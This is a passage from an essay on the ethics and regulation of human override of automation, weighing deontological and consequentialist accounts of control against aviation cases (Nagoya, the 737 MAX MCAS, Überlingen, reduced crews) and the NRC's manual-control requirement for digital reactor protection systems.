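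Even where the method reproduces every verdict, it may not explain them. Brown deliberately treats consequentialism as a claim about which actions are right, not about why they are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* points out that the method also works in reverse, since someone could restate utilitarianism in Kantian terms by assuming that an action respects humanity exactly when it maximizes pleasure. Matching the verdicts therefore cannot show which theory explains them correctly.

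W. D. Ross held that if broken promises are bad, they are bad because it is wrong to break them. Portmore argues for the opposite order, in which reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring some outcomes to others. The same disagreement arises over human control of machines. If it is bad for a machine to act unchecked only because someone had a right to check it, an analyst who counts the unchecked action as "one death" is recording a conclusion that somebody else reached. A regulator who already wanted the override could have picked 0.9 or 2 deaths and got the same answer.

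The number can still be useful for checking consistency. Seth Lazar restates his own moral theory in this form so that he can apply it when the facts are uncertain, without claiming that the restatement explains anything. If lost control is as bad as one death for today's fleet, the override should be removed once it adds more than one death. If the automation became ten times more reliable and people kept making wrongful overrides at the same rate, the override would add about 3.7 deaths over 20 years. Defenders who would still keep it have learned that they do not regard control as a benefit of fixed size. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder 2017) argues that the failure of the usual arguments for consequentializing also matters to economics and decision theory, because both sometimes use this form to represent non-consequentialist theories.

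### Giving control absolute priority

Those defenders might say that control has absolute priority, so that no number of lives can outweigh it. Such priority is not always a strange idea. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* starts from the widely accepted claim that one should save a life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches. But mild headaches are trivial, and here control would take priority over lives.

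The arithmetic also fails when there is any risk of losing control. Suppose losing control has a value of minus infinity. A one in a billion chance of losing it then has an expected value of minus infinity too, so avoiding that chance would be worth any number of deaths. In practice no design avoids it entirely, because switches jam and cables break. Every design therefore has an expected value of minus infinity, and the calculation cannot rank a design that kills ten people above one that kills a thousand.

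A lexical ranking fixes the second problem. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The analyst compares the chances of losing control and looks at deaths only to break a tie. But exact ties almost never happen, so deaths would almost never affect the choice. If one design has a 1 in 1 billion chance of losing control and kills a thousand people, while another has a 2 in 1 billion chance and kills nobody, the analyst must choose the first.

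Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, showed why it is hard for an absolute rule to exclude remote chances, as defenders might claim theirs does. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. The rule forbids killing him if he is innocent but might permit it if he is setting off the avalanche on purpose, and nobody is sure which is the case.

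Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three ways to apply such a rule and finds a problem with each. If the rule forbids any action that has some chance of breaking it, it forbids almost everything. If it forbids only actions that are certain to break it, it hardly ever applies. The third way is to forbid an action when the chance is above some level, say 5%, but the rule can then permit each of two actions while forbidding the pair. If two skiers on separate slopes each have a 4% chance of being innocent, the rule permits shooting either one but forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is nearly 8%.

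A certifier could face the same puzzle under a rule that no change to an aircraft may carry more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever locking a pilot out of the controls. Suppose a manufacturer proposes two changes, each with an independent chance of 0.6 in 1,000. Although the resulting aircraft is the same either way, the changes pass if the manufacturer submits them separately and fail if it submits them together, because their combined chance is about 1.2 in 1,000.

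Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, explains why giving a rule a large finite weight does not capture an absolutist's view. An absolutist thinks that enough good can outweigh a small risk of breaking the rule, but that no amount of good can outweigh a large risk. But in an expected-value calculation, if saving 100 lives outweighs a 1% chance of breaking the rule, saving 10,000 lives outweighs breaking it for certain.

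Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend the compromise by arguing that the two risks should not be added. On their view, a moral constraint protects each person individually, and no one faces the combined 8% risk. Each skier has only a 4% chance of being an innocent victim, so shooting both is permissible if shooting each is. This is a good answer when the risks fall on different people, but it does not help the manufacturer whose two changes affect the same pilots, because each pilot faces the combined risk of 1.2 in 1,000. Airline passengers who fly every week accumulate risk in the same way.

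A rule-maker can avoid much of the problem by regulating the design instead of the outcome. A manufacturer can be practically certain whether its aircraft has a disconnect button, even though nobody can guarantee that a pilot will never lose control. The rule "provide a means of override" can therefore be absolute without forbidding everything. Some uncertainty remains in borderline cases, such as a button that works only after a three-second delay. A more serious problem is that a manufacturer can comply with a button that nobody could use in time. To exclude such buttons, the rule-maker has to say how likely the override must be to work, which brings back a probability threshold.

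### A limit on the number of deaths

Most people who believe in moral constraints would allow breaking them to prevent a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this view threshold deontology. The threshold here is a number of lives lost, unlike the probability threshold for the skiers. In the fleet, someone might keep the override until it added two deaths over 20 years, so they would keep it if it added 0.8.

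Anyone who defends the principle should acknowledge that people with the override prevent 3.2 deaths and cause 4. If a million passengers share the added risk equally, each has an extra 1 in 25 million chance of dying in a year, and many might accept that to have a person in charge. If the risk falls on 2,000 people who live beside a site, each person's extra chance is 1 in 50,000 a year. A defender should give up the principle much sooner for bystanders like these.

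It is also better to state the limit as a rate, which would be one extra death per million operations, than as a total for each fleet. Under a limit of two extra deaths per fleet, fifty fleets like this one could have 40 extra deaths in 20 years and all comply, and an owner could comply by splitting a large fleet into smaller ones. The override now adds 0.4 deaths per million operations, which is within the proposed rate.

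*Shouldn't it matter to the victim* raises a more basic objection to moral distinctions of this kind. If it matters how a death comes about, it should matter to the person who dies. Before takeoff, passengers who care only about surviving would all choose the design with 4 expected deaths over the one with 4.8. A defender can reply that some passengers also care about other things, such as whether someone will answer for their deaths. This is reasonable if passengers do hold this view, but it makes the case for the override depend on asking them.

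Critics of threshold deontology also complain that its limits are arbitrary. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Hurd (2018) describes the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's worry that the limits are foreign to the theory and were added in desperation to escape counterexamples. One complaint is that nobody can say why the limit should be two deaths instead of 1.9 or 2.1. Another is that if deaths count above the limit, they should also count below it.

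The complaint about precision would also rule out speed limits. Nobody can say exactly why a limit should be 70 miles an hour instead of 69, but drivers need a definite number. Britain's disproportion factors of 2, 3 and 10 do not come from a formula either. A regulator can choose a number within a reasonable range and explain the range.

Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* derives a probability threshold from something firmer, a principle that almost everyone accepts. It is irrational to choose an option if another gives you at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a better chance of reaching some levels. Suppose you have tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house, and keeping a promise matters more than any amount of fun. If the chance that you promised is at least 50%, painting is better than the game in this way, so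 choosing the game would be irrational. The threshold in simple cases like this one is therefore 50%. That is of little use to a certifier, who worries about lockouts with a chance of one in a million, and it doesn't settle how many deaths a principle can justify.

The complaint that deaths below the limit should count is harder to answer. A defender of the limit can say that they do count, but the claim to control outweighs them until there are too many. This is plausible, but it makes the limit look like a price. A limit of two deaths gives the same answer as pricing control of the fleet at £4 million, as long as deaths are the only cost.

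A price and a threshold can give different results when money is involved. Suppose that removing the override would also save the owner £3 million in maintenance. Added to the £1.6 million for the deaths avoided, this brings the gain to £4.6 million, which is more than the price, so the override would be removed. Under the threshold it would stay, because only deaths can count against it. A threshold therefore includes a principle that a price leaves out, namely that financial savings cannot justify dropping the requirement.

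### What happens when automation improves

If the automation were ten times more reliable, the fleet would have 0.4 expected deaths in 20 years without the override and 4.1 with it. The added deaths would cost £3.68 per operation, compared with 80p with today's automation. A regulator who valued human control at £2 per operation would therefore keep the override today but let the owner remove it once the automation had improved that much. Under an absolute requirement, the override would stay in both cases.

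A limit of two deaths would also be exceeded, since the override would add 3.7. But a limit of five would never be exceeded in this fleet, however good the automation became, because wrongful overrides cause about four deaths in 20 years and, if their rate stays the same, the override cannot add more than that. A high limit may therefore act as an absolute rule, and a rule-maker should check for this before calling it a compromise.

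Giving human control a weight in the calculation makes sense when people simply like having it, because they may reasonably like it less as it becomes more dangerous. But a weight also lets an applicant remove the override by submitting better data, or merely more convenient estimates. A constraint is harder to remove this way, and it suits claims that should not be traded away, such as the wheelchair users' claim to a fair share of risk. But if the rule simply requires an override, the requirement will remain even when automation improves. Until somebody amends the rule, the fleet will have about ten times as many expected deaths as it would without the override.

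## Airliners: how far the pilot may overrule the aircraft

To apply a principle of human control, certifiers must turn it into a requirement that manufacturers can meet and inspectors can check. For airliners, the main example is section 25.1329 of the US aviation regulations, which covers autopilots. The version in force until 2006 required that pilots be able to disengage the autopilot quickly "to prevent it from interfering with their control of the airplane" (FAA, *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems*, 2004). This wording implies that control belongs to the pilots.

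The FAA had traditionally certified autopilots as conveniences that reduced workload and left the crew fully responsible for the flight path, according to its *Improving Flightcrew Awareness During Autopilot Operation* (1999). It expected at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times. But in 1991, an airliner cruising at 31,000 feet went into a steep bank, which the crew discovered only when a navigation warning made them check their instruments. The aircraft fell about 10,000 feet and approached the speed of sound before they recovered. Investigators found that a failed autopilot could roll an aircraft too slowly for pilots to feel it, so a crew might not know that they needed to disconnect it.

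### The Nagoya accident and the new autopilot rule

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, when the first officer accidentally selected go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The crew then engaged the autopilot while still trying to land. They pushed the control column forward to lower the nose, which moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail. The autopilot responded by tilting the whole horizontal stabilizer, which carries the elevators, to raise the nose. In that mode, pushing on the column did not disconnect the autopilot. By the time the pilots disconnected it, the stabilizer was near its nose-up limit. When engine power increased, the aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

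The Nagoya crash doesn't clearly belong to either kind of accident in the override calculation. The autopilot was correctly flying a go-around that the pilots did not want, and they were trying to correct it without knowing how it would respond. Airbus had offered airlines a modification that made the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushed hard enough on the control column, but China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

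The accident was the main reason for a study by the FAA's Human Factors Team, which included members from NASA and the European authorities and advisers from three universities. The team's 1996 report described pilots who often asked about their automation, "Why did it do that?" It also found that pilots differed on when to turn the automation off in unusual situations, and that their decisions might not match the manufacturer's assumptions. An advisory group of regulators and manufacturers worked on a new rule from 1997 to 2002, and the FAA adopted it in 2006, 12 years after the crash.

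The current *Flight guidance system* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires each pilot to have an autopilot disconnect on the control wheel or its equivalent, and an automatic-thrust disconnect on the thrust levers. The manufacturer must assess what would happen if either function failed to disengage. Under normal conditions, disengagement may cause no more than a "minor transient", a disturbance that pilots can easily handle and that may cause passengers some discomfort. The autopilot also must not create a potential hazard when pilots apply force against it, as the crew did at Nagoya.

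The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed almost the same text in its *Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) No 18/2006*, but wrote that the autopilot must not create an "unsafe condition". The FAA avoided this phrase because, in American law, finding an "unsafe condition" leads the agency to order repairs to aircraft already in service. Both authorities intended the rules to have the same effect.

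### Why the rule-makers allowed pilots to push against the autopilot

The FAA decided not to prohibit crews from overpowering the autopilot, because they might have no other option after some failures or in an emergency maneuver to avoid a collision. This reason is mainly precautionary, like the one Billings gave for keeping pilots in command. The FAA could instead have required autopilots that nobody could overpower, or told pilots always to disconnect the autopilot before touching the controls and required no protection for those who did not.

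The main dispute was whether to classify an override as a normal event. A normal override could cause only a minor transient, whereas the rule would otherwise have allowed a "significant" one, which might injure people, though not fatally. The manufacturer Dassault objected to calling overrides normal. It supported reasonable protection against them, but emphasized that the pilot in command was primarily responsible for operating the system and had to know it and follow the correct procedures.

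The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) answers that pilots do not always follow their training. Several accidents and incidents in the previous 15 years had begun when a pilot pushed against an engaged autopilot. In 1996, for example, the captain of an American Airlines MD-11 feared that the aircraft would descend through its assigned altitude. He pulled back on the column and then disconnected the autopilot, and the sudden pitch-up injured four people. The FAA held that the result of an override must be safe, whether the pilot is avoiding another aircraft or merely trying to "assist" the autopilot.

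Dassault appealed to the pilot's responsibility, and the FAA to the accident record. Dassault's argument would have left pilots with more of the blame for a foreseeable mistake, which is close to what Elish means by a moral crumple zone. The FAA's answer has the advantage that nobody has to decide beforehand whether the pilot or the autopilot will be right. It makes an override less harmful even when the pilot is wrong, which raises the break-even rate of wrongful overrides.

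The FAA also had to show that the benefits of the rule justified its costs. Makers of large airliners already met the main requirements voluntarily, so nearly all the cost fell on business jets. The FAA estimated this cost at $76.6 million in present value, using a discount rate of 7%, and valued each accident avoided at $40 million. Since the accidents would be spread over 34 years, the rule had to prevent about seven of them to pay for itself.

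American business jets had no accidents directly of this kind in 20 years, but they had four incidents. The FAA argued that these could just as easily have been accidents, and that four events in 20 years are equivalent to seven in 34. The rule therefore breaks even only if every incident would have been a catastrophe and the rule would prevent them all. If only one in four would have been a catastrophe, the benefits cover about a quarter of the cost. With a discount rate of 3%, four accidents would be enough for the rule to break even.

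The protection for overrides is easier to justify than the whole package. Its force sensor accounts for $12,000 of the rule's $52,000 cost per aircraft, and the FAA estimated the design work at $200,000 for each new type. The protection therefore makes up roughly a quarter of the total cost and would pay for itself if it prevented about two accidents. The FAA did not make this comparison. It relied partly on accidents to large airliners and on the growing complexity of business jets, which are good reasons to expect more trouble but do not show how much.

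### Designing for mistakes

A pilot who misunderstands the automation may override it wrongly or fail to override it at all. Section 25.1302, which the FAA added in 2013, requires manufacturers to design cockpit equipment that helps crews avoid such errors and manage the ones they make. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene in a way appropriate to the task. The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) justifies these requirements partly on the grounds that pilots make a positive contribution by assessing complex situations, and that even trained, alert pilots make errors.

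The section covers some intentional errors, such as when a crew ignores an alert, mistaking it for a false alarm. The manufacturer must show that the crew can detect and manage such an error. The business-jet maker Cessna suggested that the FAA concentrate on reducing false alarms instead, but the FAA replied that another rule already required this. The section does not apply to errors of skill in manual flying, so it would not have obliged a designer to prevent the Colgan captain from pulling the wrong way.

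The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main pilots' union in North America, wanted the rule to favor designs that keep crews actively involved in controlling the aircraft. It argued that involved pilots understand the situation better, notice failures sooner and intervene faster. The FAA refused to require this for every system because it could greatly increase the crew's workload. Both sides were arguing about safety, and the experiments Gawron reviewed lend some support to each.

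The FAA made almost no separate cost-benefit case for the 2013 rule. EASA had introduced the same requirements in 2006, and the FAA found that manufacturers already complied or intended to. It concluded that the American rule added no safety benefit and no cost, and that international cooperation was enough of a benefit to justify it. Cessna and the avionics maker Garmin complained that compliance was expensive, but the FAA answered that manufacturers would have to pay for it anyway to sell aircraft in Europe.

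### Hard limits and soft limits

Modern airliners also have software that keeps them within their flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads at which they can fly safely. Airbus uses hard limits, which normal pilot inputs cannot exceed. On the A350, a pilot who holds the sidestick fully to one side can bank the aircraft no further than 67 degrees, and the aircraft rolls back to 33 degrees if the pilot releases the stick. Boeing's limits are soft, so if a pilot banks a 777 beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can push harder and continue the turn.

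Supporters of soft limits argue that a pilot may need to risk damaging an aircraft to save it. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific, rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew recovered with a pull-up that reached about five times the force of gravity, twice the usual design limit for an airliner. The aircraft was badly damaged but landed safely in San Francisco. A hard limit on load would have prevented that pull-up, but a hard limit on bank angle might have prevented the aircraft from rolling over.

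Hard limits let pilots react without judging how far they can safely move the stick. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back and get close to the steepest climb the wing allows, without stalling. When the FAA certified the A350's limit on loads, it noted that pilots used to this feature may feel freer to use the full movement of the stick. It found no regulatory or safety reason to prevent Airbus from using the design.

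A limit can be dangerous if it acts on false information. Bad data triggered such protections on the Qantas flight in 2008. In 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 lost about 4,000 feet near Bilbao, Spain, after frozen sensors caused a similar problem. The crew regained full control by switching off some of the computers that supplied the data. EASA then ordered airlines to give A320-family crews an emergency procedure for doing this. Even a hard limit can therefore have an override, though using it takes knowledge and time.

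Hard limits can also disappear when pilots need them. Airbus computers drop some protections when they detect unreliable sensor data, as they did on Air France flight 447, whose crew then stalled the aircraft. *Top-Level Automation* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes a forum at which the Airbus test pilot Terry Lutz said he expected future designs to keep basic protections even after such failures. Mike Carriker, a chief pilot at Boeing, wanted pilots to practice flying by hand so that they would recognize the situation when the automation dropped out. The two proposals, better automation and better-prepared pilots, are compatible.

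The FAA has not chosen between the two designs. When it revised the autopilot rule, it considered requiring protection of the full flight envelope but rejected the idea because the benefits did not justify the cost. Most of the relevant accidents and incidents involved speed, so it only required protection against unsafe speeds. Either automatic protection or an alert that prompts the pilot to act can satisfy this requirement.

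### Special conditions and the pilots' associations

Some rules assume that a pilot can perform maneuvers that a hard limit prevents. One rule for setting an aircraft's maximum dive speed assumes a 20-second descent at a steeper angle, followed by a pull-up. The A350's high-speed protection prevents this maneuver, according to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014). When a new feature makes the existing rules inadequate, the FAA writes special conditions, which are additional requirements for that design. For the A350, it specified other maneuvers for setting the dive speed.

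Special conditions must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules, but they can also protect the pilot's authority. In March 2006, the FAA issued conditions for an aircraft with stall protection, requiring that the pilot always be able to reduce the angle of attack by using the controls in the usual way. The automation could stop the pilot from raising the nose too far, but not from lowering it. The conditions also required that ordinary maneuvers not trigger the protection's automatic increase in thrust.

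The public can comment on special conditions, but few people do. An anonymous commenter on the A350 proposal raised two concerns about accidents (FAA, 2014). The first was that the high-speed protection might malfunction and the pilot might not be able to counteract it. The second was that an automatic nose-up input might take the aircraft out of its assigned altitude band.

The pilots' union ALPA sent the only response to the conditions proposed in 2022 for the Airbus A321neo XLR, and it supported them. The FAA (2023) adopted them unchanged. It describes the envelope protection on such aircraft as designed to prevent pilots from exceeding the limits "inadvertently or intentionally". ALPA's support for the extra safety standards was not an endorsement of hard limits, but it could have used the occasion to object if it considered such limits an unacceptable loss of pilots' authority.

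At the 2012 forum, ALPA's speakers combined the two kinds of argument. Dave McKenney said that pilots remained ultimately responsible for flying the aircraft, but complained that airlines did not train all crews adequately to handle automation. Helena Reidemar called automated systems "a tool for the pilot" and not a replacement. Much of her case was practical. She argued that manual skills fade without practice and that manufacturers' design philosophies give airlines little guidance on training or the division of work.

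IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, makes the broadest claim. It demands that pilots have ultimate authority and be able to instantly override any system that affects the aircraft's flight path, speed or energy. IFALPA adds that pilots need to know continuously what these systems are doing, which requires clear indications, intuitive controls and thorough training. Taken literally, the demand for instant override goes beyond what the FAA and EASA require, since both have certified hard limits.

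IFALPA says these demands are meant to make flight safe and predictable, so its argument depends at least partly on whether overrides prevent accidents. If an override were proven to kill more people than it saved, IFALPA could defend it only by appealing to the pilot's authority. The FAA hardly ever addresses that possibility in its replies to commenters, because it treats authority as useful for safety rather than as something pilots are owed.

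### MCAS: relying on pilots to overrule the automation

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX tested the assumption that pilots will overrule automation when it is wrong. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people between them. In both cases, a faulty sensor falsely indicated that the angle of attack was too high. Software called MCAS, which Boeing had added to adjust the aircraft's handling at high angles of attack, then repeatedly tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down while the pilots pulled back. As at Nagoya, the stabilizer and the elevators were working against each other.

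The 2006 rule on autopilot overrides did not cover MCAS, which was part of the flight controls and operated only when the autopilot was off. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the electric motor from trimming the nose down. Boeing disabled this feature for MCAS, which had to work while the pilot was pulling back. Pilots could still interrupt MCAS with thumb switches on the control wheel or cut power to the motor with switches on the center console.

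The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognize an unintended MCAS input and counter it promptly. Boeing therefore classed the failure as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The classification mattered because a single sensor could trigger MCAS, and American rules do not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure. In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabilizer without reproducing the sensor fault, so the test pilots did not face the shaking control column and the airspeed and altitude warnings that the accident crews also had to deal with.

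A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The FAA's 2004 proposal for autopilots used similar times, normally less than one second to recognize an upset and at least three more to react in cruise. Such figures make designs easy to compare, but their accuracy depends on the tests behind them, and estimates of human error can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

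Three crews are known to have faced the fault in flight. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same problem. With help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, they cut power to the motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew cut the power too, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Three cases are too few to estimate h, but one success in three is far below the near-certainty that the certification required.

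The case also shows how an override can make a system less safe even if nobody misuses it, because engineers may accept worse automation before anyone has good evidence that the override will work. Suppose they could build automation that errs once in ten million operations, but settle for a system that errs once in a million because they expect pilots to catch 99% of its errors. They expect 0.1 accidents in ten million operations, compared with one if they built the better system without an override. If pilots catch only a third of the errors, there will be nearly seven accidents.

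The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to return to service in November 2020 after Boeing changed both the automation and the override. MCAS now compares two sensors and does not operate if they disagree substantially. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabilizer farther than pilots can counter with the column alone. Pilots also have to train for the failure in a simulator. The Safety Board separately recommended that manufacturers consider how a crew would respond to all the alerts it might face at once.

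### Überlingen: ranking the controller and the machine

In the collision over Überlingen, Germany, the automation was right. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet. Both had TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and instructs pilots to climb or descend. The two units communicate so that their instructions are complementary. A controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their TCAS instructed them to climb.

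The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, while the DHL crew followed their TCAS, which had instructed them to descend. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. The controller did not know what either TCAS unit had instructed, and the system did not send him that information.

The rules at the time did not clearly rank the two instructions. German investigators concluded in 2004 that the international rules, and the national and company rules based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional one, so the crew had some grounds for their choice. The same kind of conflict had already nearly caused a collision in January 2001, when a Japan Airlines crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb.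 They narrowly missed another aircraft, and the violent maneuver injured about 100 people.

In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, amended its procedures so that TCAS instructions take precedence over a controller's. Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never maneuver in the opposite direction.

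This ranking is meant to keep the crews coordinated. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. The controller's plan would probably have worked too if the DHL crew had stayed level. The aircraft collided because each crew followed a different source. Each crew needed to be able to predict what the other would do, as well as having good information. A pilot who acts independently in such a situation can defeat an instruction that would have saved both aircraft.

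This argument rests on accidents avoided, and it limits human authority more sharply than the autopilot rule does. It does not justify automation that pilots cannot disengage. Since 2009, some Airbus aircraft have had an autopilot that can fly the TCAS maneuver itself, which removes the delay while the pilot reacts, but the crew can still disconnect it.

### Reduced crews and the test of equivalent safety

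Large passenger flights now have at least two pilots, and long flights carry extra pilots so that they can take turns resting. Manufacturers asked EASA to consider letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, which would reduce the number of pilots needed. A later step might be to have only one pilot on board. Either change would leave fewer people to notice errors in the automation, and no second pilot awake in the cockpit to notice the flying pilot's mistakes.

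EASA commissioned a study of whether the first arrangement would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on interviews, a large survey, earlier research and two simulator experiments. In one experiment, crews that had to end a rest period early reported difficulty working as a team again, partly because one pilot had just woken up and had been out of touch with the flight for so long. The experiment did not show that grogginess after sleep impaired the crews' performance, but earlier research suggests that the grogginess can last up to 35 minutes.

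In another experiment, most participants found it hard to follow a procedure that barred the woken pilot from helping until a fixed recovery period had passed. They thought the procedure especially unrealistic if that pilot was the captain. Current European guidance allows one pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery. The manufacturers had in mind periods of 120 to 150 minutes with one pilot at the controls. They did not give Rutten and colleagues details of the systems that would help a crew with briefings before and after these periods, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work.

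EASA concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety with current cockpits. Its main concerns were fatigue, grogginess after sleep, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, physiological needs such as using the toilet, and how to detect that a lone pilot was incapacitated. Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that the agency had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. According to FLYER, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, took the study to mean that the idea had stalled. The association quoted the safety finding and did not need to appeal to the pilots' authority.

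The finding means that supporters of reduced crews have not shown them to be as safe as existing crews, not that reduced crews are more dangerous. The test puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the existing arrangement, and that burden can be very hard to meet. If flights with two pilots have one fatal accident in five million, an airline would need about 15 million flights with a reduced crew and no fatal accident to be 95% confident that the new arrangement was no worse, and it could not begin those flights without permission.

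Unlike an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the test does not allow savings on pilots' pay to make up for even a small loss of safety. It also does not protect human control for its own sake. If the evidence showed that one pilot with better automation was as safe as two, the test would give no reason to keep the second pilot. It resembles a precautionary justification, except that it assumes the missing evidence could one day exist.

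EASA plans to look for that evidence by introducing new cockpit technology on flights that still have two pilots. This would include systems that reduce workload and monitor whether pilots are alert. The approach exposes passengers to little extra risk, and it should show how often the monitoring raises false alarms or misses a drowsy pilot. It will provide less evidence about how well a pilot copes alone with a failure at night, because a colleague will be awake in the next seat.

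## Nuclear reactors: manual controls and equivalent safety

EASA would not accept reduced crews until somebody could show that they were as safe as two pilots at the controls. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes a similar comparison. Since 1993 it has expected reactors with digital protection systems to have separate manual controls for the most important safety functions. Since 2023 it has also let applicants propose an alternative if the plant is comparably safe. Engineers call the requirement Point 4 because it is the last of four points in the NRC's policy on digital systems.

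### How one fault can disable four channels

A reactor's protection system monitors pressures, temperatures and water levels. If one of them passes a safe limit, the system shuts down the reactor or starts emergency cooling. The system usually has several channels, each with its own sensors and electronics. In a common arrangement with four channels, the system acts when at least two detect that a limit has been passed, so it fails to act only if three or four are out of order.

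Suppose each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when it has to act. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least three of the four channels fail together is about 4 in a billion. But all four channels of a digital system may run copies of the same program. If there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that a hidden mistake in the program stops all of them, the system is about 2,500 times as likely to fail as it would be if failures were independent. Adding a fifth channel with the same program would not reduce the risk from that mistake.

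The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), a guide for its reviewers, acknowledges that most digital systems are too complex to test fully. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022), a letter from the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, describes possible failures, such as a processor locking up without warning or not finishing all its safety calculations within its operating cycle. Older analog systems can also suffer common-cause failures, but they have no software and combine fewer functions in one device.

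A manual control helps only if its signal bypasses the faulty program. If operators would succeed nine times in ten, such a control reduces the chance of failure in the example from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in a million.

An owner could create this second kind of switch by accident. In the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2022), the transcript of a November meeting, the NRC engineer Norbert Carte described some older plants in which manual switches feed into the relays that count the channels' votes. If the owner replaced those relays with a computer, the switches would feed into the computer. The control room would look much the same, but a software fault could disable the switches along with the automation.

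### What the 1993 policy required

Regulators worried about shared failures before protection systems had software. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor manufacturers to check their designs for such failures. The present policy grew out of the NRC's review of an all-digital boiling water reactor from General Electric. The commissioners approved the policy, with changes to the staff's draft, in a July 1993 memorandum, SRM-SECY-93-087.

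Under the first two points, applicants had to assess the plant's defenses and analyze what would happen if a shared failure disabled the digital system during an accident. Under the third, they had to provide a backup for any safety function that the failure could disable. The backup could be an automatic system, or an operator if there was enough time.

Point 4 required displays and controls in the main control room that were unlikely to fail for the same reason as the digital system, so that operators could start critical safety functions by hand. The staff lists five such functions for ordinary reactors: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough coolant in the reactor, isolating the containment building, and keeping that building intact.

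Before Point 4, engineering standards that the NRC has incorporated into its regulations required a manual way to start every automatic protective action. Point 4 added a requirement that, for the critical functions, a fault in the automation must not disable the manual controls too.

The staff had also wanted the controls to be hardwired and "safety-grade", meaning built to the strictest nuclear standards. The commissioners deleted "safety-grade" and treated hardwiring as general guidance, to follow where practical. They seem to have cared more about whether operators could act than about what equipment the operators used.

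An upgrade at the Oconee plant in South Carolina shows how point 3 worked in practice. The owner believed that operators had time to start all but one of the safety functions by hand if the digital system failed. The NRC's staff disagreed and required automatic backups for two functions, high-pressure and low-pressure water injection. They accepted manual action for the others, partly because of simulator tests. Point 3 therefore depended on an estimate of h, the chance that a person acts correctly and in time. Point 4 applied even where an automatic backup meant operators did not need to help.

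The expected value of this kind of override is unusually favorable because Point 4 is about starting protective actions. An operator who shuts down a healthy reactor by mistake costs the owner a lot of money but rarely endangers anyone. As with an emergency stop on a packaging line, operators could start protective actions by mistake many times for every rescue before the override did more harm than good. Point 4 does not ask designers to make it easier to stop pumps that the automation has started, which is what operators did at Three Mile Island.

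### The staff's proposal and the industry's case

By 2022 the NRC's staff thought methods for designing digital systems and estimating their risks had matured enough to justify relaxing part of the policy. Dorman (2022) asked the commissioners, in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, to allow "risk-informed" approaches, which combine risk estimates with engineering judgment. An applicant who showed that the shared failure added little risk, or that other design measures dealt with it, could then leave out a backup that the third point would otherwise require.

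Dorman, who headed the staff, did not propose the same flexibility for Point 4, because it clarified how to meet existing regulations and because, without separate controls, operators could not start critical functions by hand after a fault disabled the digital system. The second reason nearly restates the requirement. It explains what Point 4 achieves but not why a very reliable system would still need it. An applicant who wanted to depart from Point 4 could request an exemption or approval for an alternative, and the staff would inform the commissioners before deciding.

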